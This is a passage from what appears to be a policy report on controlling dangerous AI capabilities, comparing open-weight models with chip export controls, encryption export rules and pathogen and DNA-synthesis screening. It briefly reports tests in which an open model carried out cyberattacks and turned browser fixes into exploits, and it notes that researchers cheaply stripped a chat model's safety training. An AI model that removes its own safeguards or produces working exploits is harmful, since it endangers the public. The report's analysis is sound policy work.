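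*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded from an openly available model. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Lee, 2026) describes a test on Firefox, whose developers publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website. But many criminals can afford $1,000, and the result means that finding flaws early helps much less if the fixes reach users slowly.

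Defenders also use these models to find and report flaws, so the October surge is not clear evidence against open release. Nobody has publicly tied a catastrophe to GLM-5.3, which supports Lambert's view so far, but its weights have been available for only about three months.

The evidence on biology is thinner. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks and refused none of the dual-use ones. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but did not check whether the answers were correct. Neither result shows that a novice could use the model's answers to make a weapon. The marginal risk is therefore harder to judge than in hacking, where testers can see whether an attack works.

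The benefit to defenders is also smaller in biology. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to every user within weeks of learning about it, but protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. Even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took almost 11 months from the publication of the genome to their first authorisation, longer than any of the estimated lags between closed and open-weight models.

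## Restricting computing power and the record of export controls

How quickly rivals catch up with a restricted model depends partly on how much computing power they can get. Governments can restrict computing power more easily than data or weights, and since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the best AI chips out of China. It had earlier restricted exports of encryption software, but it dropped most of those controls in 2000.

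### Why chips are easier to control than information

A chip is a physical object, so a supplier can refuse to sell it, and a buyer who gets one cannot copy it. Officials can count chips and rate their speed. The tens of thousands needed to train a leading model sit in buildings whose cooling equipment is visible from space. Very few companies can make such chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing them and that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML built the machines that TSMC needed.

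Controls on these chips also leave most people unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres.

AI chips have been compared with uranium, which governments track from the mine to the reactor. Chips may be easier to control in one way, because few companies make the most advanced ones, while several kinds of nuclear equipment have dozens of manufacturers. But unlike a bomb, which contains its uranium, a finished model no longer needs the chips that trained it.

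### What a misuser needs

Controls on computing power therefore limit who can train a frontier model much more than who can adapt or run one. In early 2024, renting enough computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations (the threshold in a 2023 US executive order) cost at least $100 million. Around the same time, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat for $200, using one chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training. Running a model for one person also takes very little computing. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that a few answers could be enough to do harm, for instance if an attacker needs only one critical flaw in a power company's software.

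Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on computing power cannot reliably cover such small-scale use. They want to control training because later uses are so hard to find. That reasoning holds if the control stops a dangerous model from being built or gives officials a chance to keep its weights from spreading, but controlling training doesn't help once the weights are public.

Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. If the amount halved every eight months, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $550,000 in five years, even if chips got no cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that the richest developers gain from the same progress, so they will probably discover a dangerous ability first. That leaves time to prepare before developers with less money can afford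 the same ability.

A fixed limit on the computing used to train a model can also fail because some models do better when they use more computing on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below the limit might match one above it this way. When the paper appeared, many of these techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point, but developers were quickly improving them. Officials could instead limit computing at the point of use, but *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that such a limit would go out of date for the same reason.

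### How an export control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of export-controlled products that describes each one by its technical features, such as a chip's processing speed, and gives it a category number. A seller checks whether that category needs a licence for the destination and, if so, applies for one. Officials may grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it.

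The seller must also consider who will use the product and what for. BIS keeps a list of companies to which sellers need a licence to ship almost any American product, and Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has been on it since 2019. A product that normally needs no licence can require one if the seller knows that the buyer will use it for a prohibited purpose, such as making missiles. American officials visit some buyers after delivery to check that the goods are still there. The rules still apply when the first buyer resells a product. They also cover some foreign goods made with American technology, which is how the American government can restrict chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

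Under a 2018 law, anyone who wilfully violates export controls risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Most smugglers are motivated by money, so the threat of these penalties can deter them.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, almost all its customers were governments and armies, and American law treated it as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2005) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that software companies needed a separate licence for each export, which named the product and the customer and could take months to arrive. Companies that sold through shops or resellers often did not know who the final customer would be.

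In 1992 the government agreed to approve some products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computer over 5,000 years.

By then a much stronger program, Philip Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), was already on the internet, having appeared on the discussion network Usenet in June 1991. Weise (1996) reported in *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program* that exporting it without a licence was a felony. His lawyer, Dubois (1996), stated in *News Release* that prosecutors investigated for three years and then closed the case without charging Zimmermann. The export rules did not cover printed code, and the government did not try to stop MIT Press when it published the program's code during this period as a book, in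 a typeface that a scanner could easily read.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. The department told him that he needed a licence, at first even for the academic paper describing it. He challenged the rules in court in 1995, and the trial judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech.

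In May 1999 a divided appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. The court reasoned that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and that no court could review their final decision.

The court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the trial judge ended the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. Even if the opinion still stood, it would be of limited help to a publisher of model weights. It relied on the fact that programmers read source code, and nobody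 reads model weights to learn what the developer thinks.

The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In 1997 and 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that a machine costing under $250,000 could break a 56-bit key in less than three days. Two months later the government made 56-bit products easier to export, but by then customers wanted 128-bit products. From January 2000, most export decisions no longer depended on key length. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that officials still reviewed products before sale and could still refuse exports of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

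Foreign competition had made the old rules hard to defend. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that the industry abroad was growing and spreading to more countries. The survey covered 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). Online shopping had also given millions of honest people a use for encryption, and programmers anywhere could add it to free software.

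Diffie and Landau conclude that the controls kept encryption from spreading widely for forty of their fifty years. Much of the delay was in ordinary products, including those sold in the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to build separate domestic and export versions, so they gave Americans weak security too. This suited the intelligence agencies. Their equipment had to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second, which would have been difficult if even a few percent of messages had been encrypted. But anyone who specifically wanted strong encryption could download PGP for free. The controls therefore held back the average user far more than a careful terrorist, the opposite of what preventing misuse requires.

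The weak products also remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short encryption keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could make a visitor's browser use them.

### AI chips since 2022

Chips can't be downloaded the way encryption software can, so export controls on them should last longer than controls on encryption. But the rules have changed often, because buyers kept finding ways around them and the government changed its mind.

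| | Main change in the American rules |
|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Licences for selling the fastest AI chips, and advanced chipmaking equipment, to China |
| **October 2023** | Wider limits, which cover chips redesigned to avoid the first rule |
| **January 2025** | The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips worldwide and for the weights of some models |
| **May 2025** | An announcement that officials will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
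| **May 2026** | Guidance that a buyer with a Chinese parent company needs a licence wherever the buyer is |
| **November 2026** | Licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and formal removal of most of the Diffusion Rule |

Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the originals but were fast at the calculations AI needs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. Buyers also had a year to stock up before the second rule, and in August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's chips. When the second rule covered the A800 and H800, Nvidia designed the H20, which was slower at calculation but had plenty of the fast memory that is useful for running models.

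The H20 then became part of a trade dispute. Officials restricted it in April 2025 and let sales resume that summer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the resumption as a concession to get China to ship important industrial materials again. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Such a deal could undo years of restriction. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

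The Diffusion Rule would have been the first general American control on exporting model weights. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but exempted those whose weights were already public. Industry and allied governments objected to the rule, and in May 2025, two days before most of it was due to apply, officials announced that they would not enforce it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the November rule, confirms that the export category for weights no longer exists. Nobody knows how well the Diffusion Rule would have protected closed models, but because of the exemption, it could not have stopped an attacker from downloading an open-weight one.

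Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could rent them in data centres abroad, an obvious gap in the export controls. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found no limit on this before November and no public figure for how much they rented. Foreign subsidiaries may have been another gap. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used them to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips for 18 months, though Trump administration officials dispute that the rules ever allowed it.

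Under the November 2026 rule, sellers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined chip speed, which is equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip of 2023. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until February 2027 to get a licence or end the service. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, from which officials fear they could be diverted to China.

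The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the rule has already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The firm thinks Chinese developers may train more models at home and run them abroad.

### Smuggling

Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China are rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached the country illegally the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis now says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is about a million chips. Some may have arrived legally before a rule covered them.

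Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this trade. In one of the larger cases, the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, which would be about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats suspect officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips in Singapore and want its records.

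A government can miss a false customer even at the narrowest point in the supply chain, where it has to watch only one manufacturer. TSMC made chips that went to Huawei through another company, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a commentary by Lennart Heim, one of the lead authors with Sastry.

### What the controls achieved

The clearest sign that the controls have worked is the small size of China's AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted its cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity its computers could use, then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably there. They estimated that the site had about 113,000 working chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. This is roughly 7 percent of the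 capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

That estimate has a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

China has the buildings and electricity it needs for computing but is short of chips, and especially of the fast memory they need. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put its data-centre capacity of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West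 on compute* attributes the gap in large part to controls on chipmaking equipment, although poor software also makes Chinese chips harder to use.

Smuggling could weaken this result considerably. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, and a million smuggled H100s would have more computing power than all of them combined.

The controls look much less successful when judged by Chinese models, since the best open-weight ones are only about three months behind the leading closed ones. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer with a fourteenth of its rival's computing power should trail by about two and a half years. The real gap is shorter partly because a leading company puts only some of its chips into any one training run and uses others to serve customers and try ideas that fail. A follower can also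 copy the ideas that worked, train on a stronger model's answers and rent chips abroad.

The shortage has had some effect. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model. Without the controls, Chinese models might be level or ahead, so a short lag does not prove that the controls failed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to catch up on tests that year anyway, and argued that total computing power matters more because it determines how widely a country can use AI in its economy.

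Critics reply that the controls gave China a reason to build its own industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects the chip shortage to more efficient models, a rise in open releases and faster progress on Chinese chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at one site (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). China was working toward its own chips well before 2022, so it is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. If they did speed up China's progress, Washington has gained several years of advantage but will have less influence over the supply chain later.

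### A rival state and a terrorist

Most of these controls are meant to slow a rival state. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes their purpose as limiting China's pursuit of advanced AI, which takes enormous numbers of chips. A leaky control can still serve that purpose, because a government that gets a tenth of the chips it wants can do less.

A terrorist needs one copy of a capable model and somewhere to run it. A server with eight H100s can run many open-weight models, and it has only about 1 percent of the computing power that the November rule allows Chinese customers at each data centre. Renting such a server cost about $1,000 a day in early 2024. BIS could not lower its limit far enough to stop this without requiring licences for a large part of the ordinary cloud business. The terrorist might also be outside China, or might not need to rent anything, since an old gaming computer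 can run a small model.

Chip controls can still affect terrorism indirectly by delaying a Chinese company's release of a model with a new dangerous ability, which could give defenders useful time. But a shortage of chips also gives companies like Moonshot more reason to publish their weights. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the controls could increase what a terrorist can download.

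Officials blurred the same distinction in the encryption debate. Diffie and Landau point out that most American interception targeted other countries, many of them friendly, but the government justified its controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. After the attacks of September 2001, one senator called for new limits on encryption, but he found no support and dropped the idea within weeks. There was no evidence that encryption had helped the hijackers avoid detection.

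Controls on computing power would do more to prevent catastrophic misuse if governments also applied them to domestic developers, who are likely to reach a dangerous ability first. A government that knew who was buying tens of thousands of chips could require tests before a large training run and secure storage for the weights afterwards. Sastry and colleagues would reserve such controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for, and would exempt small-scale computing. The government would then have to watch a few dozen companies and almost no individuals. This approach would work only while training a dangerous model remained expensive, and it would need China's agreement, because Chinese developers could otherwise release a model with the same ability a few months later.

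## What the control of dangerous biology shows

Governments have controlled dangerous pathogens for much longer than they have controlled AI chips, and at several of the same points. They have restricted who may hold pathogens, which experiments scientists may do and publish, and who may order the DNA to build a pathogen from scratch. Pathogens, like model weights, are hard to contain because they can be copied, and anyone with a live sample can grow more.

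### Registering laboratories and people

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Possessing the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud over false details in his order, and he got probation. In 1996 Congress passed a law on such transfers. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, the law required the health department to list the most dangerous agents and toxins, known as select agents, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories.

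The 1996 law did not cover a laboratory that simply kept a select agent. Two laws passed after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 closed that gap. A laboratory must now register, store its agents securely and keep detailed records, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the law denies access to "restricted persons", including people with criminal records and foreigners from certain countries.

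In 2010, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for signs that these laws had damaged research. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control. After 2002, scientists published more papers each year and more newcomers joined the field. The work did not shift to a few large institutions, although the researchers had expected it to.

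But each paper cost much more. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that $1 million paid for an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and 3 afterwards. The cost of an Ebola paper roughly doubled. Scientists told Casman that they had to record tiny volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory, and that research money was going to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that clearance to enter a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998, but that new staff now waited six to nine months.

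The laws may not account for the whole increase. Federal money for this research grew very quickly after 2001, and a field growing that fast spends a lot on buildings and training before it publishes anything. The control organism, *Klebsiella*, does help with another finding. Authors left select agent research faster than before, while *Klebsiella* researchers did not leave their field any faster.

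American anthrax researchers also wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues, but only in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The strictest rules hardly applied to that work, so caution seems to have spread beyond what the law required. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by the scientists Casadevall and Relman that the controls might hinder work on treatments and so leave the public more vulnerable. The 2010 study partly supports their warning. It found that research continued, but that the same money produced much less of it.

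### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who handled anthrax as part of his work on vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland.

Ivins killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in Ivins's care, but that it did not prove they had. More than 100 other people had access to that material. Government lawyers defending a related lawsuit questioned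 in a court filing whether Ivins's laboratory had the right equipment, then corrected the filing.

The anthrax case is still a serious problem for gatekeeping, even if the FBI named the wrong man. Only a few laboratories held the strain used, so the most likely culprit is still someone with authorised access or someone they supplied. The rules in 2001 were weaker than today's, but a check for criminal convictions would not have excluded Ivins, who had none. A panel that reviewed his psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have had to assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it afterwards.

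New funding in response to the letters also increased the number of insiders by bringing newcomers into the field. AI developers could face the same problem if they hire more people to study a dangerous model and give each of them access to its weights.

### Whether to publish

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. The US government had helped pay for both projects. Supporters expected the research to help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that the new viruses would escape or that somebody would copy them.

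That December a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods. In January 2012 the scientists agreed to pause such experiments. But nobody had a practical way to give the methods to the researchers and health agencies that needed them while keeping them from everyone else. (Bloomfield and colleagues' Biosecurity Data Levels would provide a way to do this for data.) Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case. The journals had published both papers in full by June.

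The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, much as the State Department had told Bernstein about his encryption paper. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence.

By the time the board met, the experiments were finished and many scientists knew the results. Withholding the methods could at most have delayed an expert who wanted to repeat the work. The American government has since tried to intervene earlier, when scientists apply for funding.

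### From reviewing research to refusing to fund it

| | Main change in American policy |
|---|---|
| **2012** | Federal agencies review seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins |
| **2014** | Universities must review such work too, and the government pauses funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| **2017** | Funding resumes, with extra review for work that may create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen |
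| **2024** | One policy replaces the earlier ones and covers more agents |
| **May 2025** | Executive Order 14292 suspends funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and orders a new policy |
| **July 2026** | The new policy bars federal funding for such research |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Parker (2024) told a Senate committee that COVID-19 had revived the debate over this research, because the virus may have come from a laboratory incident. Other scientists think the evidence points to an animal origin.

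Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research is "dangerous" if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making an agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
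- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or rebuilding an agent that has died out.

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss of farm trade. Mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, fall under the first outcome.

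Research that might produce one of these outcomes can still receive funding after review. The lead researcher first declares in writing whether a proposal may fall into either category. If it may, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund the project, they write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the banned category. A single national board advises the agency, normally within 90 days, or 30 for expedited cases. Researchers have an interest in declaring their work harmless, so the board may audit up to a quarter of those declarations each year. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

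The ban applies only to federal funding, but an institution that takes any federal life-science money must evaluate all its research and report privately funded projects in either category every year, though it may continue them. The policy encourages companies with no federal funding to follow the rules and warns that ignoring them could affect future grants. According to the policy, stopping private work would take an act of Congress. The 2025 order also called for a strategy on research without federal money, but the Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* notes that the 1 November 2025 deadline passed.

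The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A federally funded team may therefore train a model that designs new pathogens, but the policy would apply once the team proposed to make one of those pathogens.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the earlier policies used a limited list of pathogens, while the new one is based on what the research could lead to. A list is easy to apply but omits new agents. A rule about consequences can cover them, but scientists may not know in advance whether it covers their experiment. For example, researchers often adapt a virus to mice to test drugs against it, which changes the hosts it infects. Whether they may do so depends entirely on how a reviewer judges the consequences for society.

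Scientists who wanted tighter rules have raised this objection too. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of risky pathogen research, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. 虎嗅网 also reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 would stay paused. About half of them are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that paused work must wait until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review board.

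These objections are stronger than the general complaint that regulation slows science. If half the paused projects concern a disease that is unlikely to cause a sudden epidemic, much of the pause delays research for little protection.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratory controls are of little use if someone can make a pathogen without obtaining a sample. Scientists built poliovirus from chemically made DNA in 2002, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private companies then began working to prevent misuse. DNA suppliers are in a similar position to a cloud company renting out chips, since nearly all their customers are honest and they can refuse the others.

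*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) describes two checks. The supplier first compares the ordered sequence with those of listed pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the sequence. A list cannot include every dangerous sequence, particularly new ones designed with AI, so researchers are developing software that looks for sequences with dangerous functions instead. Stricter screening catches more threats but also flags more harmless orders. Checking customers is also hard because an attacker may work at a real laboratory.

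DNA suppliers have done badly in tests of their screening. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA sent to a private address. In 2024 MIT researchers, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Neither test produced a working virus, and assembling one from fragments takes considerable skill, but the second test suggests that most suppliers' screening would not have stopped a skilled buyer. Screening can improve after a failure. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI-redesigned toxins could get past existing screening software, and a patched version then caught about 97 percent of those most likely to work.

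Screening was voluntary until 2024, when the White House made it a condition of federal research funding. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the 2024 rules relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. A policy of 5 November 2026 replaces that self-vouching with verification by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy from approved suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years.

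The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that a new machine may run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Similar controls on AI chips would let officials restrict what a buyer does after delivery, which ordinary export licences do badly.

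The policy leaves a gap for older machines, because it only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. Gronvall raises this objection in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) and also warns that people can alter existing DNA without ordering any. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries about buyers who divide their purchases among suppliers, each of which would then see only part of what they were buying. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

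The largest gap is that private buyers can still use a supplier that does not screen. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. It also notes that major American suppliers support a law covering the whole market, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules, and the House has its own bill. An open letter published by GEN (2026) in June called for mandatory screening and records. Congress has passed neither bill, and the November policy does not take full effect until October 2027.

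A national law would not bind foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that many would adopt American standards anyway to keep American customers. Berman wants a binding international agreement because otherwise the least regulated country could supply everyone, but expects that large economies will have to lead by controlling access to their markets. Controlling market access is more likely to work for DNA than for open-weight models, because publishers can give those models away without American customers.

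### What liability has added

Criminal law has contributed more than civil claims. A 1989 American law allows life in prison for developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon. In 2001 Congress also made it a crime to possess an agent without a peaceful justification, even if prosecutors cannot prove that the owner planned an attack. Police can now act as soon as someone like Harris acquires the bacteria without such a justification.

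The same laws have caught careless scientists. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes Tom Foral, a University of Connecticut graduate student who faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed. In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, told his university that vials of the bacteria were missing. A jury later acquitted him of most charges related to the bacteria but convicted him of many others, mainly over research contracts, and he went to prison for two years. Such cases may make researchers follow the rules more carefully, but may also discourage them from reporting a loss.

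Civil liability has had one important test. The widow of Robert Stevens, the first person killed by the anthrax letters, sued the federal government for failing to guard its anthrax. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such dangerous material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent outsiders from obtaining and spreading it. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011. Like the Alaskan ruling on the explosives store, the Florida decision could help victims of an attack with stolen model weights. But the payment came ten years after the attack and was too small to influence a government that spends billions on biodefence.

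Liability also helps enforce the newer restrictions. Both 2026 policies tie compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, so a university that falsely certifies that its research complies could owe damages even if no outbreak occurs. The threat is credible because a university has money and a reputation to lose.

The threat of punishment depends on identifying the attacker. In the anthrax case, that took nearly seven years, and the finding is still disputed. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats better attribution as a deterrent. Suppliers' records of DNA orders could help investigators, though not if the attacker grew a natural pathogen.

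### Why a quiet record proves little

No deliberate attack with a pathogen is known to have killed anyone in the United States since 2001. This is only weak evidence that the stricter rules worked, because attacks were rare before them too. Suppose that without those rules the country would have suffered one deadly attack every 50 years on average. The chance of none in 24 years would then be e^(−24/50), or 62 percent. If the rules cut the risk by nine-tenths, the chance rises to 95 percent.

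The quiet period is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if the rules work that well as if they do nothing. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 61 percent confident that the rules work that well. Twenty-four years without an attack rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, only rates above about one attack every eight years. The record is even weaker evidence about an engineered epidemic, which might occur only once in 500 years without any controls.

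Other explanations fit the same record. Few people want to start an epidemic, and those who want to kill can usually get guns or explosives more easily. The work is also difficult. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and Japan had few controls on pathogens, yet the cult's biological attacks failed. Its anthrax was a harmless strain, which could suggest that access to a virulent one was a real obstacle, but the cult made many other mistakes. If a lack of skill has prevented most attacks, the past is a poor guide to a period in which AI models can supply some of that skill.

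Some attacks may also go unrecognised. In 1984 followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with *Salmonella*, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials blamed restaurant workers' hygiene until Rajneesh accused his former aides a year later. The group had bought the bacteria from a commercial supplier through its own medical laboratory, a buyer that many customer checks would have approved.

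Tests and inspections provide better evidence because they can reveal failures before an attack. The MIT team showed with only 38 orders that DNA screening was weak, whereas counting attacks might have taken centuries to show this. In 2015 the Army discovered that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had for more than a decade been sending out supposedly dead anthrax samples that contained live spores. The samples had reached nearly 200 laboratories. Dugway was registered and its staff were vetted, and because nobody fell ill, the problem did not show up in the number of attacks or deaths.

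## How much each approach must know about users

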